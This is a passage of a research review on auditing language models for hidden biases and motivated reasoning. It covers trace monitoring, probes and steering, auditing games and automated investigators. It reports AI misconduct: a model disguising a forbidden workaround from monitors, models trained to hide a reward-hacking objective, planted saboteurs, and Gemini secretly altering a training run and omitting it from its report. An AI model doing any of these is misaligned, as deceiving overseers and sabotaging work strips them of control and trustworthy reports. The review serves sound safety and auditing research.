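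### Searching for biases that traces never mention

A hint test checks for an influence that the experimenter chose. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that nobody had thought of. They applied it to seven models making decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. For loans, the search works roughly as follows:

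1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. For each attribute, the language model writes instructions for adding and removing it. The program uses them to make two versions of each application. Another model rejects attributes whose two versions also differ in other ways.
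3. The model under test decides on both versions. The search drops an attribute if more than 30% of the responses from pairs with different decisions cite it as a reason.
4. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version more often than chance would allow. The test starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages, and its threshold is stricter the more attributes there are.

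In one test of 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one matched pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one application and acceptable in the other, much as the trained loan model did with expenses.

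The 3.7 points equal a net 93 approvals. With the reported *p*-value, this implies that roughly 355 decisions changed, about 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 against. Many of the individual changes were therefore probably random, so one pair of contradictory traces can illustrate the bias, but establishing it takes hundreds of pairs.

Every gender bias the search found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured the minority group. The search also found attributes the researchers had not planned to study, including formal writing in loan applications and, for one model, fluency in Spanish in job applications. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The search detected 34 of the secret ones, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all the open ones.

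The search can miss a bias if the language model never suggests the relevant attribute or if the effect is too small to pass the strict threshold. It also counts an attribute as mentioned when the trace dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast's traces often mentioned demographic details, sometimes with a denial that they mattered, so the search excluded many attributes for that model. The search could therefore miss a bias that is explicitly denied in the trace, even though a false denial would be a particularly clear sign of motivated reasoning.

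Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether it comes from a preference or a belief. People can add attributes to their search, so an auditor could include the stated use of a judge's label. This would combine a consequence test, which checks whether the stated use changes the judge's decisions, with a check on whether the reasoning traces mention that use.

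### How far monitors can rely on traces

The main argument for reading traces is that some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing down its steps, which a monitor can then read. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx that traces tend to be faithful in these conditions. Young describes a related argument by Baker and colleagues that a trace can help detect misbehaviour even if it doesn't fully match the computation behind it.

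Korbak and colleagues (2025), several of them OpenAI researchers, also supported monitoring. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, their paper called traces a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's tests support the claim that traces are valuable, since monitors that could read Astra's traces did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final answers. Longer traces generally helped.

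The first difficulty with applying this argument to motivated error is that a trace can be necessary for a task without containing everything that influences the answer, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out. A judge may need to write out a comparison of twenty instructions with twenty actions, but it doesn't need to write that it would prefer to uphold the refusal.

Second, many judgements don't require written reasoning, and models can do more and more without it. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve about half of the mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol can solve about half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Even so, deciding whether an assistant refused to write fake reviews is much easier than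 solving a half-hour mathematics problem.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to put incriminating information in its traces. It adds that these findings came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Under such instructions, Astra could deliberately underperform without monitors noticing. But the system card reports that Astra was also harder to monitor in tests without such instructions, which are more relevant to motivated error. In one set of programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's wording consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, though not necessarily with deliberate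 concealment.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Monitors that saw the full record could still detect written working when a task required it. These findings support using monitors to catch elaborate sabotage more than to catch a biased label, which may require only one word.

Future model designs could weaken monitoring further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' concern about Astra's looped design, in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning traces.

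### Training against suspicious traces

If training penalises traces that a monitor flags as suspicious, a model can avoid the penalty either by no longer making the error or by still making it without writing about it. A penalty based only on the trace rewards both equally, so training may produce whichever requires the smaller change.

Suppose a judge returns 60 false labels in 100 cases, and its reasoning traces mention the training consequence in 40 of those 60. A developer penalises every trace that mentions the consequence, and after further training none do. The training worked if the judge now returns 5 false labels, but if it still returns 60, a monitor that reads the traces will miss the 40 it used to catch. The developer can't tell from the traces which has happened, because none of them mention the consequence in either case.

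Scores that ignore the written reasoning can also widen the gap between that reasoning and the model's behaviour. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Keeping penalties off the trace is therefore sensible but may not be enough. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's traces were under no significant direct grading pressure, yet the model became better at controlling them during training. The company is still investigating why, but has found that this happened as Astra became able to do more without written reasoning. A developer who does train on traces should measure the result with a test that doesn't depend on them, such as a consequence test on new cases.

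### Motivated errors that a trace can expose

What an auditor can learn from a judge's trace depends on how the preference affects the verdict.

| How the preference acts | What a single trace is likely to contain | What an auditor needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recognises the correct label but reports the other one because of the consequence. | Often an explicit discussion of the consequence | The full trace, not a summary or the final answer |
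| The judge adopts a strained reading of the rubric. | The strained argument | The rubric and a capable monitor, since Howe and Carroll found that such arguments can persuade a small one |
| The judge gives the same facts different weight in different cases. | Plausible reasons | Traces from matched cases, read side by side |
| The verdict is settled before the judge starts writing. | Plausible reasons, or nothing | A consequence test, or measurements of the model's activations |

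The first kind is the easiest to find, but only if the judge writes the consideration down. If a judge recognises the correct label but omits its reason for rejecting it, its trace looks the same as that of a judge in the last row. Reading more traces won't help in either case, because the evidence isn't in the text.

If a trace discusses the training consequence, the auditor can resample those sentences, as in the blackmail experiments, to measure how much they influenced the label.

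## Measurements inside the model

A judge model may reach a verdict before it writes its reasoning trace. If so, an auditor has to look for evidence in the model's activations.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer adjusts a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes it to the next layer. In gpt-oss-20b, the list has 2,880 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from such a list. The simplest kind is linear:

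score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each number in it, and *b* is a constant. The researcher fits *w* and *b* to examples with known labels, then tests the probe on new examples. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. Steering pushes the activations along some direction *v*, with strength α, while the model is running:

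*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

Auditors can use probes to test whether the activations contain some information, and steering to test whether changing the activations can change what the model does. A positive result on one test does not imply a positive result on the other.

### Probes for answers that follow a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on questions from MMLU, AQuA, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Each model answered every question once without a hint and once for each option, with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly just given, or a tag marking one option as correct.

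Mirtaheri and Belkin then labelled each response as motivated, aligned or resistant, as defined earlier. The supposed previous answer produced the most motivated responses, and the tag produced the fewest. Models switched answers most readily on everyday knowledge and kept their own answers most often in algebra. For the probes, they left out traces containing words such as "hint" or "expert", except in the test with the supposed previous answer.

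Their main probe, a Recursive Feature Machine, is nonlinear. It scores a new activation *x* by its similarity to each training example *x*′:

K(*x*, *x*′) = exp( −(1/*L*) √((*x* − *x*′)ᵀ *M* (*x* − *x*′)) )

The similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they become more different. *L* sets how fast it falls, and *M* determines which differences count. The program starts with a rough *M*, finds the directions that most affect its predictions, gives them more weight, and repeats this ten times. The method usually did better than a linear probe, though not for Llama once the trace was complete.

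Mirtaheri and Belkin report results as AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen motivated response a higher score than a randomly chosen response of another kind. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The probes reached 65% to 82% using only activations from before the first word of the trace.

That is well above chance but modest for an auditor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are motivated and both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread. With an AUC of 82%, a threshold that catches half of the motivated responses also flags about 90 of the other 900. With an AUC of 65%, it flags about 260 of them. A probe like this could help an auditor choose responses for closer inspection, but it couldn't establish whether any single response was motivated.

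The comparison with a trace monitor covered only motivated and aligned responses, because resistant ones are easy to spot by checking the answer against the hint. The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the prompt, full trace and answer and judged whether the audited model would have answered differently without the hint. The probe did about as well as the monitor before the audited model had written any trace. At the end of the trace, the probe did better than the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a narrower one for Llama. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* (2025) reports that similar probes worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

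The comparison somewhat favored the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples with the same model and the same kind of hint, while the monitor had only instructions. A larger monitor might also have done better, as Howe and Carroll found with their trained models.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features contribute to the behaviour. Motivated and aligned responses differ only in what the model answered without the hint, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the hint agrees with the answer the model was already leaning towards. That agreement is useful to know about, but a probe could detect it even if the activations contained nothing like a motive.

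A label that marks the influence of a hint does not identify a learned preference. To study a preference, an auditor would need labels from a consequence test. A response would count as motivated if reversing the stated consequence changed the judge's verdict. For example, the auditor could train the probe on refusals about surveillance and test it on refusals about fraud.

### Following the hint through the trace

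Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. In their illustrative example, Qwen answered MMLU questions that came with an expert's hint. A probe on layer 20 identified the hinted option correctly 99% of the time at the start of the trace. Its accuracy fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even when the trace never mentions it.

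The dip in accuracy in the middle may also mean that the information is stored at other tokens, since each of these probes reads the activations at only one. The hint stays in the prompt throughout, and the model can draw on it at any point without copying it into every token.

At the end of the trace, the probes identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, and they were highly accurate even when the model had rejected the hint. A model's activations can evidently still encode a hint that the model didn't follow, so finding the hint there is not evidence that the hint changed the answer.

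Attribution graphs can trace a hint's influence more directly in a single case. Researchers build one by replacing parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation, then calculating how much each internal feature contributes to later features and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, a user asked the model to check a calculation and mentioned having got 4. The calculation required multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5. The model could not work out the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8. The graph linked this figure to the user's 4 and to the upcoming multiplication, which means the model had worked backwards from the user's answer.

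The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. The researchers could trace how the conclusion led to the argument for it, so this evidence fits Kunda's description of motivated reasoning more closely than a probe score does. But it comes from one prompt, the graph only approximates the model, and the user supplied the favoured conclusion.

### When a choice becomes readable

The same work found that Claude plans rhyme words before it completes a line of verse. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) notes this finding and examines whether reasoning models also make decisions before they start to reason. The decision it studies is whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. The experiments used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL.

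A linear probe predicted the choice from activations recorded before the first word of reasoning. Its AUC was above 90% for all four combinations of model and test set, and above 95% for three of them. More than 80% of these early predictions matched the probe's predictions at the end of the reasoning.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then subtracted the average activation before "no tool" decisions from the average before "tool" decisions, and steered the model along the difference. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the strongest steering setting, with 100 examples in each cell.

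| Model and test set | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

They summarise the range as 7% to 79%. Steering along an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, changed no decisions at all.

The traces often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it could not play music. With steering, its reasoning ended in a decision to set the volume to 100. Two judge models sorted the changes in reasoning into six categories, and they agreed on the category for 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of them, Qwen invented facts, values or user intentions to support the call. In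 the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. When steering suppressed a call on that test set, the reasoning usually became longer and more hesitant.

Some of the invention follows from the task, because a model that calls a tool without the necessary information has to make up a value for the missing field, however it reasons. Even so, these traces are good evidence that a model can write arguments for a choice an experimenter has pushed it towards.

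These results are weaker evidence that the models had decided before reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived the steering direction from activations before the reasoning trace, but they also applied it while the model was writing, so it could have worked by changing the reasoning at every step. The early probe may also have detected features of the request more than the model's decision. If the prompt lists no tools, for example, a probe could predict from that alone that the model won't call one.

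*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) included a control for this problem. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent at a given moment in a group conversation. Before the model began to reason, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with an AUC of 66.4%, hardly better than the 63.1% of a classifier that saw only the text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 97.6%.

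Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a copy of the model to give its decision immediately. A probe on that copy reached 99.7% at the end of the prompt, compared with 62.1% from the text alone. The two versions therefore formed their decisions at different times on the same task because they were trained differently.

The 97.6% needs careful interpretation because, by the end of a trace, the activations also reflect the text the model has just written, and a probe may be detecting a conclusion already stated there. Mendi and Bent therefore tested whether the reasoning mattered by cutting traces short. This changed many decisions, but replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect came from disrupting the format, because without reasoning the model nearly always chose to speak. Compared with filler, the first half of the real trace moved decisions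 back towards the original ones, so its content had a modest influence.

The difficulty of the question matters too. In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b answered MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. At each point in a trace, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and with a monitor that read the trace so far.

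On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start of the reasoning trace, while the monitor needed much more of it. When DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

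Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the monitor's did. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller gap between the two benchmarks. On MMLU, the answer also tended to be readable earlier in larger models in the DeepSeek family, presumably because they had learned more of the answers.

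The term "performative" makes the extra reasoning sound more deliberate than the evidence requires. Training that rewards correct answers does little to discourage a model from continuing to write after it has found one. The signs of doubt in the traces were also not merely performative, since reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary MMLU traces but only 2.0% in those where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout.

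The probes weighted activations from every token so far, whereas linear probes that read one token at a time performed near chance on the same task. This supports the suspicion that the dip in the hint experiment reflects where the information is located rather than whether the model still has it.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fall between these. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. The forced choice changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace. When the trace contained an explicit commitment to a move, the forced choice had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

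| Task | Model's training | When the choice became readable |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool or not | General reasoning model | Before the trace |
| Recall a fact (MMLU) | General reasoning model | At or near the start |
| Answer a hard science question | General reasoning model | Gradually, during the trace |
| Choose a move in a grid | General reasoning model | About halfway through |
| Speak or stay silent | General model, reasoning switched on | During the trace |
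| Speak or stay silent | Fine-tuned to decide immediately | Before any output |

Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in tasks and training. A model can settle an easy choice before it writes its first word, but it needs written steps for a harder one. Training a model to answer immediately makes the decision happen earlier. The studies also used different methods, and only some compared their probes with a text-only baseline, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

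Deciding whether an assistant refused an order is easy, so a judge's literal reading may be available before its reasoning trace begins, even if its verdict is not. Opus 4.8's wrong labels came disproportionately from its longest deliberations, which suggests that some of those verdicts formed during the reasoning. But a judge that had already settled on a label might also need many words to justify it. An auditor with access to the weights could train a probe to detect "refused" or "obeyed" on conversations where nothing is at stake, then apply it to the disputed cases. If the judge's label was "compliant" but the probe's output stayed at "refused" whatever the stated consequence, that would point to an independent preference, while an output that changed with the consequence would point to an entangled one.

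### A direction that tracks preferences

Researchers can also probe for the preference itself. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They fitted a utility to each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations after it had read the task, and called the probe's weights the preference vector.

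On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the fitted utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. For topics left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Both probes did better than one trained on the output of a separate program that encodes only what a text is about. Instructions also changed the predictions. Adding a statement to the prompt that the model adored cheese raised the probe's scores for tasks involving cheese, roughly in line with the model's choices.

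Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices by adding the preference vector to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Gemma chose the favoured task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on the direction of steering. A random vector of the same size had no effect. None of the steering methods they tried had a comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe's predictions were more accurate for that model.

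Another experiment tested whether the vector stayed the same when the model adopted a different persona. An "evil" persona's task rankings were nearly uncorrelated with the default assistant's (−0.15), but the probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's choices, with a correlation of 0.24. The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones under the default persona, and this order reversed under the evil persona. Steering along the same vector changed the choices of all six prompted personas, from about 5% to about 95% on average.

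The personas therefore seem to share part of the representation, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. When Gilg and colleagues compared the default Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned to be sadistic, a probe trained on either model was nearly useless on the other. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* similarly concludes that models encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas. An auditor who trains a probe on a model's default persona should check it again with the judge's deployment prompt.

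The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, quite strongly in both models, which complicates an audit. If a judge's activations score high along this direction when it considers the label "compliant", the judge may favour that label or may represent it as correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling a preference from a belief thus reappears inside the model. An auditor could address it by collecting some statements that are true but unwelcome and others that are false but welcome, then looking for a direction that tracks either truth or welcomeness, but not both.

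Steering along the vector could also override refusals of harmful requests and reduce how often the model raised ethical concerns about long documents. This is some evidence of entanglement, since steering that changes what the model prefers also changes what it notices or mentions, but part of the effect may come from the strength of the steering. Gilg and colleagues don't claim to have found the only direction that tracks preferences. Several directions at right angles to one another tracked preferences on tasks like those in the training data, which makes it hard to identify any one of them as the preference.

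These measurements concern a model's preferences about which task to do. A model acting as a judge that favours keeping refusals out of the bad examples has a preference about the consequence of its answer, and the same direction in the model's activations may not represent both kinds of preference.

### Readable information that does not control behaviour

A model may not use everything a probe can read from it. In the results for Gemma and Qwen, for example, the more accurate probe belonged to the model that the researchers could not steer.

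Okcu and colleagues examined the inference more closely in their grid, where they knew the true position and the best move at every step. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the model valued each situation, *g*, from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is the value lost by choosing a move other than the best one under those beliefs:

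gap = max over moves *a* of E[*g*(result of *a*)] − E[*g*(result of the chosen move)]

E is an average over the situations the model might believe it is in. Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. Moving up would be worth 3 from the first cell and 0 from the second, for a weighted average of 2.4. Moving left would be worth 1 from the first and 2 from the second, for a weighted average of 1.2. If the model moves left, the gap is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2.

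The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probes' accuracy at identifying the agent's exact cell also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning apparently made the moves more consistent with the estimated beliefs and values without making the beliefs sharper.

The estimate of the model's values is unreliable. It correctly predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. It also depends on the assumption that the model is noisily rational, the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. If the model moves partly out of habit, the fitted values will partly reflect that habit.

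In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it. This somewhat resembles a judge recognising a refusal and labelling it "compliant", but the model presumably had no preference for hitting walls. A mismatch between what a model can report and what it does is therefore not enough to establish a motive. The auditor also has to show that the mismatch follows the model's preferences.

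In their experiments, information that could be read from the model's activations did not necessarily control its choice of move. A probe on the last few tokens of reasoning could estimate how settled the model was on a move. Steering at those tokens towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with those from another decision redirected the choice in 20.8% of cases. Changing the text was much more effective. Adding one sentence claiming that the second-choice move was correct switched the model's preferred move every time its confidence in the original was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that confidence was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence switched it in 9.6% of cases.

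The model may still use the information the probe found. The probe measured how settled the decision was, while the steering tried to change which move the model preferred. The researchers may also have chosen the wrong layer or direction. Gilg and colleagues' results illustrate how much such choices can matter. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of their experiments on Gemma, described the effect of steering as weak but statistically significant, whereas the later version reported almost complete control.

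Successful steering is limited evidence that a model normally relies on a signal, because a strong artificial push can change behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Removing a signal that is already there is a better test of whether the model relies on it.

An auditor could find the direction in a judge's activations that best separates the standard prompt of a consequence test from the reversed one, then remove that component while the judge works. If the judge uses that component, its rate of wrong labels under the standard prompt should fall towards the rate under the reversed prompt. Removing a random direction should make no difference. The auditor would also check the judge's accuracy on conversations with nothing at stake, because a drop there would mean the removal had damaged its reasoning in general. The test requires the model's weights, so only Anthropic,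 or someone it gives access to, could run it on Claude judges.

### Motives a model could state but does not

Probes require the auditor to decide in advance what to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, which identifies the representations a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. The paper calls these representations the J-space. Models can report them, keep them active on request, and use them for intermediate reasoning steps that they don't write down.

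The J-space also passes one kind of causal test. According to Anthropic, when researchers prevented Claude from using J-space representations, it still interacted normally but lost its more complex abilities. When "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

A motive could appear in the J-space without appearing in the trace. If a judge infers that "non-compliant" would count against future refusals and takes this into account without writing it in the trace, the lens might pick up words related to training or punishment. An auditor could compare the lens readings under the standard and reversed prompts, then block the relevant contents and see whether the label changes.

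A J-space reading that shows no sign of a preference would be less informative than one that does. Anthropic says that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts. A preference that slightly changes which facts come up, as the unmentioned hints seemed to do in Macar and colleagues' experiment, might bias a verdict without the model ever being ready to state it.

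## Blind audits and reports on models in use

Most of the tests so far require the experimenter to suspect something in advance, because they have to choose which hint, identity or consequence to change. An auditor who receives a finished model may have no idea what it favours. Researchers practise for this with auditing games, in which one group trains a trait into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

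### A hidden objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the trait was a tendency to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it not to admit why.

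The model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. The resulting quirks share only one feature, which is that the model has learned that reward models score them highly, so Anthropic concludes that it had acquired a general objective of earning high scores. Such an objective is closer to a preference about outcomes than a trained habit of recommending gambles or approving Canadians is. A further test could convince the model that reward models no longer give higher scores for chocolate. The model should then stop adding chocolate, unless adding it is only a habit.

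Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. They had different levels of access, and one team could not see the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the quirks and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded, and the one without the training data failed.

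Auditors found many oddities by talking to the model, but conversation alone did not explain them. When they asked about the chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model replied vaguely that it added depth of flavour. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and it sometimes gave hints when auditors wrote the opening words of its answer. Teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. They could then read the full list there or ask the model for all the information it could give on the subject.

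On the fastest team, one researcher found this data in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that are easier to interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. An ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning worked equally well, so the success didn't depend on extracting knowledge that the model was hiding.

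The autoencoder did better when the search started from the behaviour itself. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes. The features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some about reward models' errors, and switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. An auditor who saw only the odd recipe could use this method to find the reason for it.

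Four teams are too few to establish how much each kind of access helps. The game was also unusually easy because a small set of documents explained the model's preference, which may not be true of a preference that nobody planned.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B but did not repeat the game with teams. Their version revealed its secret less often. In Anthropic's tests, the original model revealed something about reward models' errors in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when made to complete a third-person description of itself. Both methods almost completely failed on the new model. An automated interviewer also got almost no confessions, even when the researchers told the interviewer the secret.

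The researchers found one internal feature that was active when the model exploited quite different errors, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. The same feature was active on the training documents about reward models. It also responds to chemistry and technology in general, so an auditor who didn't already know the answer might have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether it would have helped a team.

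Another version, trained by a different method, did not extend its quirks to the errors that training had left out. It seems to have learned separate habits. An auditor who saw only the rewarded quirks could easily have attributed the same objective to both versions.

### Automated investigators

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore built investigator agents, which are language models with auditing tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an agent solved the original game in 13% of attempts. It often stuck with an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

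If the attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75% of the time. Pooling therefore helps only to the extent that a person or program can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the figures may be too favourable.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave investigators a wider range of targets by training 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, withholding information from people who might harm animals, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They varied how the models learned the behaviour and how they learned not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

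With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations did less well overall. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

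A tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool, and it never tried one of the simpler ones in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled the agent. Steering a target towards honesty often made the target admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other runs, the agent had an accurate description of the behaviour but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one target became steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

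The last failure is particularly relevant to motivated error, because finding a behaviour is easier than explaining it. *AuditBench* counts a run as successful when the agent names the behaviour. An agent that correctly reports "this model is sceptical of AI regulation" has not found out whether the model favours weaker regulation or believes that particular laws would fail.

A human auditor still made a large difference in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of simulated tasks for each model. Using these transcripts, a researcher sorted all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would sort them all correctly about 3% of the time. He put the probability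 of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. The harmless models also behaved erratically, which raised their average scores. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A judge model that mislabels only refusals about surveillance could go unnoticed in the same way if its developer checked only its overall accuracy.

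These saboteurs were deliberately made easy to catch. Human and model auditors have not reliably caught deliberate flaws in research code. An automated auditor may also have preferences, as the mislabelled audit reports described earlier suggest. Lynch and colleagues warn of a case in which a research agent sabotages an experiment it objects to, and the model reviewing the transcript shares the objection and doesn't report the sabotage.

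### Deciding between a mistake and a choice

Researchers know the right answer in an auditing game, but not when a model misbehaves without having been trained to. Besides the judging experiments, Lynch and colleagues report simulated workplaces in which models act as agents over many steps. To decide whether a model made a mistake or a choice, they consider what it appeared to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its trace, and what happened in nearby runs of the same scenario. The table applies these four kinds of evidence to two of their cases.

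| Evidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly alters a training run | GPT-5.5 helps a company founder mislead investors |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent beliefs | It thought the run would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. | It had read a record of a $35,000 payment to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice yet. |
| Alternatives | It could have refused, which would have made the disagreement visible. | It could have refused to send the notice. |
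| Trace | It planned to "intervene subtly" and decided not to mention this in its report. | It never mentioned fraud. |
| Nearby runs | It intervened in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly and 8 times openly. | It recognised the problem and refused in one run, and warned the investors itself in another. |

There is strong evidence that Gemini changed the run deliberately. Its trace, its false report and its later admission under direct questioning are all consistent. It planned how to avoid notice, which it would have had no reason to do if the change had been an accident. The open interventions also show that it could have acted on the same objection openly.

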